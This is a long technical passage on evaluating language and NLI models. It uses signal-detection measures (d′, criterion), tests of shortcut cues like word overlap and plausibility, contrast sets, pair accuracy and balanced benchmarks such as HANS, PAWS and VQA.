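The researchers chose steering strengths that kept sensitivity close to its original value, so this evidence shows that steering can move the criterion alone, but not that sensitivity stays intact whenever the criterion changes. For two of the four retrained models, a statistical test could not rule out a meaningful change in sensitivity.

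### Sensitivity below zero

Some of Laubrock's models had a negative d′. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on newspaper texts, which means that human texts tended to give it more evidence for "AI" than AI texts did. A response preference cannot cause this, because it moves the threshold for all texts alike. That raises or lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, and it can't push the hit rate below the false-alarm rate when AI texts tend to give more evidence for "AI" than human texts do. The mixture model leads to the same conclusion, since J equals the share of answers a model works out, which cannot be negative.

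d′ can be negative without many wrong answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, Laubrock's models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, and the reversed order appeared only in the probabilities.

A rule that works on one kind of text and fails on another could produce such a reversal. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell AI from human texts using a model's internal activations. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, probes trained on newspaper texts tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones, which suggests that the features that identify AI writing can differ between newspapers and chat, and can even point to human writing in chat.

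Without worked examples, LLaMA2-Chat-13B accepted slightly more of the non-entailed HANS constituent pairs than of the entailed ones, which gives a d′ of −0.67. A preference for "entailment" can explain why both acceptance rates are high, but not why the rate is higher for non-entailed pairs. The entailed and non-entailed pairs use different templates, so the model may have had trouble with one or two entailed constructions.

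### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

Linguists have argued over the same distinction in another task. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were, and each model judged every sentence ten times. Overall accuracy was between 56% and 59%, and no model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Since there were equal numbers of each kind, the overall accuracy and the share of "yes" answers determine all the other figures:

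| Model | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences right | Ungrammatical sentences right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **davinci2** | 60.0% | 69% | 49% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| **ChatGPT** | 75.0% | 82% | 32% | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| **davinci3** | 89.1% | 95% | 17% | 0.64 | −1.29 |

The models differ much more in criterion than in sensitivity. The result for davinci3 closely resembles BERT's on HANS, but overlap between a premise and a hypothesis cannot have caused davinci3's result, because each of its questions contained only one sentence.

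Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards "yes" and insensitive to the violations. Their 80 human participants did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and much better on the ungrammatical ones. People's answers also changed less than the models' when a sentence was repeated.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on everything except sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, on which people also scored below chance.

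The models also received the exact prompt that the human participants had seen, which asked for the letter C or N. The bias towards "yes" then disappeared in every model except davinci2. But davinci3 stayed near chance, so the new prompt changed that model's criterion without making its answers much more accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants.

Some of the gold labels were doubtful too. Hu and colleagues note that 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classed as ungrammatical. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that Hu and colleagues' re-evaluation holds humans and models to different standards.

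Unlike a yes-or-no judgment, a comparison of two sentences requires no threshold, because anything that makes a model more willing to accept sentences in general affects both and cancels out. But a shift in threshold cannot fully explain why the two methods disagree. If they used the same evidence, a d′ of 0.64 would predict about 67% correct comparisons, but the actual figure is nearly 100%. Close matching of the sentences in each pair explains part of the difference, because it removes variation in length and vocabulary that makes single sentences hard to judge. The probabilities probably also contain information about grammar that davinci3 did not use when asked for a verdict.

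Whether that information counts as ability depends on why someone is testing the model. A researcher who wants to know what it learned from its training text should look at the probabilities, but someone using it to check grammar needs correct verdicts. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "auxiliary oversight", their term for overlooking other factors that can make a competent model perform badly.

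Probe results can also lead us to overestimate a model's ability. Laubrock's probes separated AI from human chat messages with a median d′ of 1.35, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73. The texts themselves contained the information needed to tell them apart, so finding it inside a model does not show that the model can use it to answer a question.

A related dispute concerns comprehension questions that resemble HANS pairs. In one, Franck was avoided by Lucy and Flavia, and the task is to decide whether Franck avoided anyone. The intended answer is no. According to ICREA, a Catalan research institution, the 2024 study that introduced these questions found that language models collectively did significantly worse than people.

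Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the questions to 120 new participants. People were 85% accurate when they could see the statements and the question together, and 73% accurate when the question came afterwards and they could not look back. The original study had reported 90%. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, did better than people who could look back.

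Part of the difficulty is what counts as a correct answer. Four in ten questions ask about actions such as kissing or hugging, which people often return. If Mary kissed Alice, it is reasonable to guess that Alice kissed Mary, but that counts as an error under the answer key. Both people and the weaker models made more mistakes on these questions. People also checked the scoring of 840 longer answers from models. At least 80% of these raters agreed that 191 answers marked wrong were right, and that 54 marked right were wrong.

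Rakshit and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Llama 2 70B assigned to "yes" and "no", and the correct word was more probable for every question. Unlike the comparison between two sentences, this one involves a threshold, so a strong enough preference for "yes" would make "yes" more probable for every question. The model's perfect score therefore shows that it had no preference that strong with this prompt. By contrast, the chat version of Llama 2 70B, given Yuan and colleagues' prompt with three worked examples, got only 3.6% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right. Many of those pairs also test who did what to whom.

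## Testing whether the suspected cue drives the answer

HANS alone cannot show what triggers a model's "entailment" answers, because every pair in it has complete word overlap. A model that answers "entailment" because of the overlap and a model that always answers "entailment" would give the same answers on all 30,000 pairs. To tell them apart, researchers have to test them on pairs without complete overlap.

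Accuracy on MNLI partly fills this gap, since more than 99% of MNLI pairs lack complete overlap. BERT's MNLI accuracy is too high for it to have answered "entailment" nearly as often there as it did on HANS. The same is true even of SPINN, which had the lowest MNLI accuracy of the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested. With 67% accuracy, SPINN could have answered "entailment" on at most two thirds of MNLI pairs, but it did so on 94% of HANS pairs.

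So none of the four models favors "entailment" on every dataset. But HANS also differs from MNLI in grammar and style, and a model that predicts "entailment" whenever a sentence is unlike its training data would also be biased toward that label on HANS but not on MNLI. The SNLI comparison by Rajaee and colleagues is a better control, because crowdworkers wrote both the pairs with complete overlap and the pairs with slightly less.

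### Crossing the cue with the gold label

A fuller test uses both entailed and non-entailed pairs, with and without the cue, which makes four groups. The invented figures below show how often three models might answer "entailment" in each group.

| Model | Cue present, entailed | Cue present, non-entailed | Cue absent, entailed | Cue absent, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the overlap shortcut** | 98% | 90% | 84% | 20% |
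| **Prefers "entailment" in general** | 98% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| **Does some of both** | 98% | 90% | 92% | 55% |

The three models have identical results in the first two columns, which show what HANS measures. They differ most in the last column. Without the cue, the first model's rate of wrong "entailment" answers falls by 70 points, the second's stays the same, and the third's falls by 35.

The pairs without the cue need the same grammar as the pairs with it. If their grammar were simpler, a model that guesses "entailment" when it handles difficult grammar badly would do better on them and wrongly appear to have followed the shortcut. One way to remove the cue without changing the grammar is to use synonyms. "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails neither "The lawyer visited the doctors" nor "The attorney visited the physicians", but only the first hypothesis takes all its words from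 the premise.

A model may reject the new hypothesis because it hasn't learned that physicians are doctors, so the test also needs entailed pairs without the cue. A model that simply failed on synonyms would reject those too, but the first model in the table still accepts 84% of them.

Splitting accuracy by gold label alone works for HANS because the cue is constant. On a test that mixed the four groups in equal numbers, the first model would get 91% of the entailed pairs and 45% of the non-entailed pairs right. A model that ignores overlap would get the same scores if it answered "entailment" to 91% of entailed pairs and 55% of non-entailed pairs, whether or not the cue was present.

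Splitting accuracy by whether the shortcut gives the right answer distinguishes these two models. The shortcut is right for entailed pairs with the cue and non-entailed pairs without it. The first model gets 89% of those pairs right and 47% of the others, while the model that ignores overlap gets 68% of both groups right. In HANS, the cue is always present, so splitting by correct label gives the same two groups.

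On ordinary data, splitting accuracy by label can miss a shortcut entirely. So few non-entailed MNLI pairs have complete overlap that a model could get all of them wrong and hardly lose any non-entailment accuracy.

### From a correlation to an edit

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, applies this kind of comparison to cues that nobody has specified in advance. The language model GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns, and writes a short program for each that checks whether a pair has it. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate patterns from the 625 candidates, then kept ten that were strongly associated with a label in two separate portions of the data.

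The odds ratio measures the association between a pattern and a label. It is the odds of the label among pairs with the pattern divided by the odds among pairs without it. A high odds ratio is a property of the data set, so testing whether a particular model uses the pattern takes two further steps.

The first step, screening, uses pairs that have the pattern but not the label associated with it. For word overlap, these are the neutral and contradictory pairs that share many words. The researchers compared how often the model wrongly predicted "entailment" for these pairs and for non-entailed pairs without the pattern. In the table of invented figures, this means comparing the two non-entailed columns.

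All ten patterns passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the screening did not distinguish the models. Something other than the cue can also cause a higher error rate. A non-entailed hypothesis that shares most of its premise's words often differs from an entailed one in a single detail, so a model that compared meanings imperfectly would make more mistakes on such pairs even if it didn't count shared words.

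In the second step, GPT-4o rewrites individual pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the same label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without being given the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o rewrites the pair again. The researchers then measure how much the edit lowers the tested model's probability for the label associated with the pattern. They count a pattern as used if the average drop exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

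| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than two shared words** | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| **Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence** | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 | Both |
| **Shared words exceed 40% of all the words used** | Entailment | 3.1 | 11.4 | Both |
| **Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise** | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
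| **"Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence** | Contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 | Both |
| **Negation word in the hypothesis** | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| **Words like "all" or "none" in both sentences, negative in only one** | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
| **"There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis** | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
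| **"And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis** | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | BERT |
| **"Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis** | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Correlation alone could not have revealed this difference, because the odds ratios come from the training data, which was the same for both models. Ranking the patterns by odds ratio would also have been misleading. The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one not confirmed for either model, and the largest drop came from having more than two shared words, which occurs in 88.5% of entailed pairs.

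The last pattern in the table failed the test, but this is weak evidence that BERT ignores it. Its average drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drops for two patterns that passed. It failed because the researchers had only 27 edited pairs, which gave them about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They think the models probably don't use the pattern, but for BERT the result is better described as inconclusive.

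### How far to trust the edits

The word-overlap edits start from entailed pairs, where the cue supports the correct answer. Removing shared words means paraphrasing the pair, which can make the entailment harder to recognise. This may explain some of the 11-to-15-point drop. The size of this effect could be measured with edits that reword the pairs just as heavily but keep the overlap.

Some edits may also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 edited MNLI pairs and judged that 45 kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of all edits changed the label and a model's predictions changed accordingly, its average probability for the old label could fall by up to 10 percentage points even if the model used no shortcut.

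Two results suggest that this does not explain everything. Both models received the same edited pairs, and for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's probability fell by less than three points. RoBERTa is more accurate on MNLI, so changed labels should have affected it at least as often. The researchers also ran the procedure on film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Removing these words while keeping the review's verdict changed BERT's probability by less than one point on average. Rewriting a text therefore does not always reduce a model's confidence, although a long review has many other words that express the same opinion.

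An edit can also pass the program's check without removing the cue. In one published example, the hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to a statement that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style "is unknown". The program counted the negation pattern as removed because its list of negation words includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general would still detect it in the edited sentence, so a test using such edits can underestimate how much the model relies on the cue.

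The average drop of 15 points is far smaller than the 85-point gap between BERT's two accuracies on HANS. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the edited pairs usually contain other evidence for the right answer, and none of the three overlap patterns requires every word of the hypothesis to appear in the premise. The edits are evidence that overlap influences BERT's answers on ordinary MNLI pairs, but they do not show that overlap accounts for nearly all of BERT's errors on HANS.

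### Hypotheses that a model already accepts as true

A cue can lie outside the sentences. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whether language models answer "entailment" because they have learned elsewhere that the hypothesis is true, which the researchers called the attestation bias. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs such as "Geysers are common to New Zealand" and "Geysers are found in New Zealand", where the first sentence entails the second but not the reverse.

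They first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one that could apply to the same kinds of people or things. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", they replaced the premise that Bush was governor of Texas with the premise that he resided there. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the new premise, but it is as familiar as before.

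In this random-premise test, the gold label is always "non-entailment" and the cue varies, whereas HANS keeps the cue constant and varies the gold label. A general preference for "entailment" would raise the rate of wrong answers equally whether or not the model had judged the hypothesis true. But the models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had judged the hypothesis true (1.9 times as often for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

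McKenna and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and found that 9.6% of the hypotheses still followed from their random premises, and another 3.8% were unclear. If those pairs were as common among the hypotheses a model judged true as among the rest, they would make the ratio look smaller than it is. They could inflate it only if they were more common among the hypotheses judged true.

The researchers also kept the label and removed the familiar facts, by replacing the names in each pair with placeholders such as "location X", with rare names or with common ones. GPT-3.5's entailment accuracy fell from 92.3% to 75.7% with placeholders, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common names. This fits the idea that the model had been relying on remembered facts.

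LLaMA's results fit less well. Its entailment accuracy fell by only 1.5 points with placeholders but by 14.7 points with common names. Both replacements removed the memorized facts, so the new names must have had some other effect. McKenna and colleagues suggest that models are worse at drawing new inferences about things that appear often in their training data. The replacements also produced strange sentences, such as one in which Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith, which could have contributed to the drop.

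Finally, they split the original pairs by whether the attestation bias would give the right answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where the bias was right and 10.8 where it was wrong. When placeholders replaced the names, the scores were 67.1 and 18.8. GPT-3.5 judged only two of the hypotheses with placeholders true, so remembered facts can hardly explain the remaining 48-point gap. The pairs on which the bias fails may be harder for other reasons, and a split by cue and label isolates the effect of the cue only if the groups are otherwise alike.

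### Plausible and implausible sentences with the same structure

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) examines a related cue, whether a sentence describes something likely. It uses centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Readers who know about animals can guess who chased whom without working out the grammar, but that knowledge doesn't help them with "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

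The test has 360 sentences, half of them plausible, with one to six embedded clauses each. To make the implausible ones, the researchers gave each noun verbs that belonged to another noun in the same sentence. They asked 9,720 questions about who did what, how many people or things the sentence mentioned, and what led to what. The questions were open, so a preference for "yes" or "entailment" could not affect the results.

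Plausibility mattered most for the simplest questions. Averaged over three models without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on questions about what someone or something did was 78.8% for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. On questions about the consequences of an action, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences (20.4%) than with plausible ones (14.8%).

Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this overstates the usual effect. Their accuracies for three levels of question difficulty and six levels of embedding give an average gap of about 8 points, almost all of it from the easy questions.

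They also tested each model with reasoning switched on, using DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3. These are the results for sentences with six embedded clauses, with accuracy on plausible sentences first:

| Model | Easy, no reasoning | Easy, reasoning | Medium, no reasoning | Medium, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 81% / 43% | 95% / 92% | 56% / 57% | 84% / 71% |
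| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 55% / 33% | 79% / 69% | 47% / 34% | 76% / 56% |
| **DeepSeek** | 46% / 20% | 90% / 69% | 56% / 56% | 65% / 57% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in every case. On easy questions, it cut Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3 and roughly halved Gemini's, but reduced DeepSeek's only from 26 points to 21. On medium questions, the gap grew for all three models. Reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model less sensitive to plausibility, even when it makes the model much more accurate.

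If a model relies on plausibility, its errors should be likely-sounding answers rather than random ones. For example, Gemini was given a sentence in which a bicycle orbited an ambulance and the ambulance cycled around a train, but when asked what the bicycle did, it answered "cycled around". Counting such errors would give stronger evidence than the gap in accuracy, because the gap could also arise if implausible sentences caused more errors of every kind.

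The two sets of sentences differ in wording as well as plausibility, and the implausible verbs are often longer. One plausible sentence ends with the verbs "snapped released saw followed ate died", while an implausible one of the same depth ends with "subpoenaed arrested took food orders from ruled against rescued photographed". The boundaries between actions are harder to see in the second list. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they changed both plausibility and how often words occur together, and argue that the two cannot be separated.

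The comparison between the models and people is too small to be of much use. Each human accuracy figure comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence. Plausibility helped at two levels of embedding, hurt at one and made no difference at another, a pattern that could easily be due to chance.

### Cues that occur together

Even a clean edit may remove several cues at once. In *UNMASK*, GPT-4o removed all the patterns it could from each pair, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. The three overlap patterns are so similar that an edit that removes one will often remove the others. The nine patterns confirmed for BERT may therefore amount to about three separate cues: shared words, negative or absolute words, and the length of the hypothesis.

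When the researchers applied the method to online comments labelled for toxicity, they also ran a stricter version that removed one pattern and kept the others. In that version, exclamations, one of the ten patterns, no longer had a significant effect on BERT. They do not report running the stricter version on MNLI.

Overlapping patterns can also give results that seem to conflict. According to the edits, RoBERTa relied on negation words in the hypothesis, but not on the combination of "no" or "none" in the hypothesis with "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise. Yet every pair with the second pattern also has the first. RoBERTa may respond more to "not" and "never" than to "no" and "none", or the edits for the two patterns may have differed in some other way.

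McKenna and colleagues separated two cues that often occur together. A hypothesis that follows from a more specific premise tends to use a more common word, as when the premise says "sprint" and the hypothesis says "run", so a model could do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb. To test this without interference from remembered facts, they used random premises and replaced names with placeholders. The models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more common wording.

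The three HANS shortcuts raise the same problem because they are nested. A model that wrongly accepts "The actor slept" after "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" could be following any of them. Two small edits would narrow this down:

- **Add "often" before "slept" in the premise.** All the words of the hypothesis are still in the premise, but they no longer form an unbroken run. If the model now rejects the hypothesis, it was probably following the subsequence or constituent shortcut.
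- **Change "actor" to "performer" in the hypothesis.** This removes complete overlap as well. A model that still accepts the hypothesis is not following any of the three shortcuts.

Neither edit changes the gold label. Making the same edits to the entailed version, which has "because" in place of "if", would show whether the model becomes less likely to predict entailment for any edited sentence. The edits cannot separate the subsequence shortcut from the constituent shortcut, because that requires a different kind of sentence, with a run of words that is not a complete phrase.

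Unequal difficulty also complicates comparisons between different kinds of sentence. BERT got only 4% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right but 16% of the constituent pairs, although every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence pairs may be harder in themselves, or that BERT may follow a broad rule but make exceptions for some constituents.

An edit that removes one cue can also add another. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses. This reduces the word overlap between the premise and hypothesis without changing the label. But it also makes the hypothesis longer, and *UNMASK* found that both BERT and RoBERTa associate long hypotheses with "neutral". If a model moves from "entailment" to "neutral" after such an edit, the cause could be the lost overlap,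 the added length, or both. Adding the same phrase to the premise too would restore the overlap without changing the length of the hypothesis, so comparing the two versions would help separate these causes.

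## Label-flipping pairs and balanced test sets

While the edits in *UNMASK* remove a cue and keep the label, other tests keep the cue and change the label. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". These two examples form a label-flipping pair. A program that only matches words gives the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong.

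Researchers can score each label-flipping pair as a unit. They can also build a balanced test set, in which a cue occurs about equally often with each label and so no longer helps predict the label.

### Test items edited by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that data set builders edit some of their test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. The edited versions of an item are its contrast set. In one task, a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photos. The original sentence says that two chow dogs are face to face, and the editors changed "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or replaced a photo. They did not check a model's answers while editing, because that would have biased the set toward that particular model's mistakes.

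Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are four of the results:

| Task | Original test accuracy | Accuracy on edited items | Sets with every item right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is a film review positive?** | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| **Does an argument support a claim?** | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| **Yes-or-no questions about a text** | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
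| **Is a sentence true of two photos?** | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The last column counts a set only if the model gets the original item and all its edited versions right. We can't use this column to compare tasks because the sets differ in size. Each film review has one edited version, while each photo item has about two and each yes-or-no question has nearly five. A coin toss would get two items right 25% of the time, but three items only 12.5% of the time.

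The edited items could simply be harder. To check this, the researchers answered items from four of the data sets themselves, each skipping any they had edited. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the film reviews, while the model's fell by 9.6 points. On a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may explain a good part of the model's drop on that test.

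### What pair accuracy adds to the two accuracies

Pair accuracy is the share of label-flipping pairs in which a model gets both members right. The accuracies on the two labels limit what it can be. Suppose that every pair has one entailed and one non-entailed member, and let P be pair accuracy and W the share of pairs with both members wrong. A model gets two answers right in a share P of the pairs, none in a share W, and one in the rest. The average number of right answers per pair is therefore 1 + P − W. It is also a_E + a_N, so:

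- P = a_E + a_N − 1 + W = J + W

Since W can't be negative, P is at least J, or zero if J is negative. P also can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies. P therefore lies between max(0, a_E + a_N − 1) and min(a_E, a_N).

| a_E and a_N | Lowest possible P | P if errors are independent | Highest possible P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100% and 0%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **97% and 12% (BERT on HANS)** | 9% | 11.6% | 12% |
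| **99% and 41%** | 40% | 40.6% | 41% |
| **70% and 70%** | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| **50% and 50%** | 0% | 25% | 50% |

When J is positive, the gap between the limits is 100% minus the higher of the two accuracies. Pair scoring therefore adds almost no information to a result like BERT's on HANS, where the model gets nearly every entailed example right. Nearly every pair it fails must be one where it answered "entailment" twice.

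Pairs tell us most when the two accuracies are similar. Three quite different programs could score 50% on both labels:

- One tosses a separate coin for every example and gets 25% of the pairs right.
- One answers according to something that both members share, such as their topic. It says "entailment" to both members of half the pairs and to neither member of the other half, so it gets no pair right.
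- One works out half the pairs and gets the other half exactly backwards, for a pair accuracy of 50%.

Splitting accuracy by label can't distinguish these programs. It misses the topic shortcut because that shortcut favours "entailment" on some pairs and "non-entailment" on others.

The film reviews show how a model can fail in this way. Given its accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2%, the model should get both reviews right in at least 78.0% of the pairs, and it did so in 77.8%. (The small discrepancy may arise because the first accuracy covers more reviews than the ones edited.) Because this is about the minimum, the model must have given the same verdict to both reviews in nearly every pair it failed, even though the edits had changed the correct answer.

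A model can have a pair accuracy of zero even if it responds to the difference between the members of each pair. Dong and colleagues note that, on the paired questions in FLIPACT, a permissive model may answer "yes" to both and still give the correct "yes" a higher probability.

### Facts and fibs about films

*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) uses pair accuracy as its main score. Annotators watched 53 films and wrote 868 pairs of claims about the plots. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ in as few words as possible. Models judged each claim separately, without being told that it belonged to a pair.

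The last two columns below follow from the reported accuracies and the formula for P:

| | Claims right | Pairs right | Same verdict on both claims | Both claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 90.5% | 84.1% | 12.8% | 3.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79.8% | 63.8% | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| **GPT-4o** | 73.2% | 49.8% | 46.8% | 3.4% |
| **Aria, without subtitles** | 50.0% | 2.5% | 95.0% | 2.5% |

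Aria, an open-weight model, had 50% accuracy on single claims, the same as random guessing. Random guessing would get both claims right in 25% of the pairs, but Aria did so in only 2.5%. It gave both claims the same verdict in 95% of the pairs. These figures don't show which verdict it preferred. Zaranis and colleagues observed that several models tended to reject both claims, and separate accuracies for true and false claims would show whether Aria did too.

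Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy falls from 79.8% on single claims to 63.8% on pairs, mostly because a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that got 79.8% of each kind of claim right, with independent errors, would get 63.7% of the pairs right. The human score may be slightly too high, because people could remember the first claim in a pair when they reached the second.

### Changing the premise or the hypothesis

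Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers make the edits for both NLI and film reviews. For NLI, they asked workers to revise one sentence in each of 2,500 SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, without unnecessary changes. Some workers revised only the hypothesis, and others only the premise. Each original pair received four revisions, one of each kind for each of the other two labels. Three other workers then checked every new pair.

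In one example, the premise describes an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair in a crowd, and the hypothesis is that an elderly woman is in a crowd. A worker replaced "woman" with "person" in the premise, which changed the label from "entailment" to "neutral".

The two kinds of revision gave very different results. The table compares BERT, which received both sentences, with a simpler model that received only the hypothesis. Both were trained on the full SNLI training set.

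| Model | Original pairs | Revised hypotheses | Revised premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 90.4% | 74.3% | 54.3% |
| **Hypothesis only** | 69.0% | 53.2% | 15.4% |

The 15.4% follows from the design. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, one for each label. A model that can't see the premise gives the same answer all three times, so it is right exactly once. When it is right on the original, which happens 69% of the time, it is wrong on both revisions. In the other 31% of cases, it gets one revision right. Its expected accuracy on the revisions is half of 31%, or 15.5%.

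Revising the hypothesis gives no such guarantee, because new hypotheses can contain the same cues as the old ones. When workers turned an entailment into a contradiction this way, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. Test builders should therefore edit only the sentence that does not contain the suspected cue.

Word overlap is harder to control because it depends on both sentences. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise removes a word that the hypothesis uses. A model that relied on the amount of overlap might correctly stop predicting "entailment", but only because the overlap fell. To test the overlap shortcut, an edit has to change the meaning while keeping the overlap, as swapping the judge and the actor does.

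### Balancing each question

Visual question answering (VQA) models could often guess the answer to a question about a photo without using the photo, much as hypothesis-only models in NLI guess the label without the premise. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". Making "yes" and "no" equally common in the whole data set would not remove these cues, because each of these openings would still favour one answer.

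Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question. They showed workers a question, its photo and answer, and 24 similar photos. The workers picked a photo for which the question made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people answered the question for the new photo.

A model that sees only the question can't get both members of such a pair right. The accuracy of one such model fell from 48.2% on the original data to 41.4% on the balanced data, then rose to 43.0% after training on balanced data. It could improve without seeing the photos because a model that guesses one of the two correct answers to every question would score 50%.

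For the same reason, average accuracy on a balanced set can be misleading. One model that did see the photos and was trained on the original data scored 50.3% on the balanced set, but it answered correctly for both photos in only 13.5% of the pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%.

Balancing also left out some of the questions where guessing works best. Workers found no suitable second photo for 22% of the questions, partly because some answers are almost always the same, as when they had to find a banana that isn't yellow. For another 9% of the questions, the most common answer was the same for both photos.

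An average can also hide results on label-flipping items when most items keep their label. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) includes a Spanish test in which 717 edits made a true claim false, while 15,059 changed a false claim but left it false. The pooled accuracy gain from fine-tuning was only about a tenth of the gain on the label-flipping edits.

Unreadable answers made these results even harder to interpret. The model without fine-tuning gave no readable verdict on 75.6% of the label-flipping edits. Its accuracy was 73.7% on the rest, but 18.0% on all the edits if unreadable answers count as errors.

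### Balancing word overlap

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) balances word overlap for a task close to NLI, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but mean different things. Such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs, a standard data set for the task. Only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

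The researchers generated new sentence pairs with two programs. One swapped words within a sentence, which usually changed its meaning, and the other translated sentences into German and back, which usually preserved it. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

BERT trained on the Quora pairs got 90.5% of ordinary Quora test pairs right, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. That part of PAWS is unbalanced, since only 31.3% of its pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and always answering "not a paraphrase" about 69%. BERT would get its score if it accepted every paraphrase and rejected only about 3% of the other pairs. Other combinations would give the same score, and Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each label.

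The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model's scores rank paraphrases above other pairs. BERT's was 35.1%, while a random ranking would give about 31%. A stricter threshold would therefore not have made BERT much better at telling paraphrases from other pairs.

The Wikipedia part of PAWS is closer to balanced, with 44.2% paraphrases. After training on it, a simple model that compares the words and two-word sequences in the two sentences scored 55.8%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would give the same score, so similar wording no longer helped. BERT reached 90.4% with the same training data.

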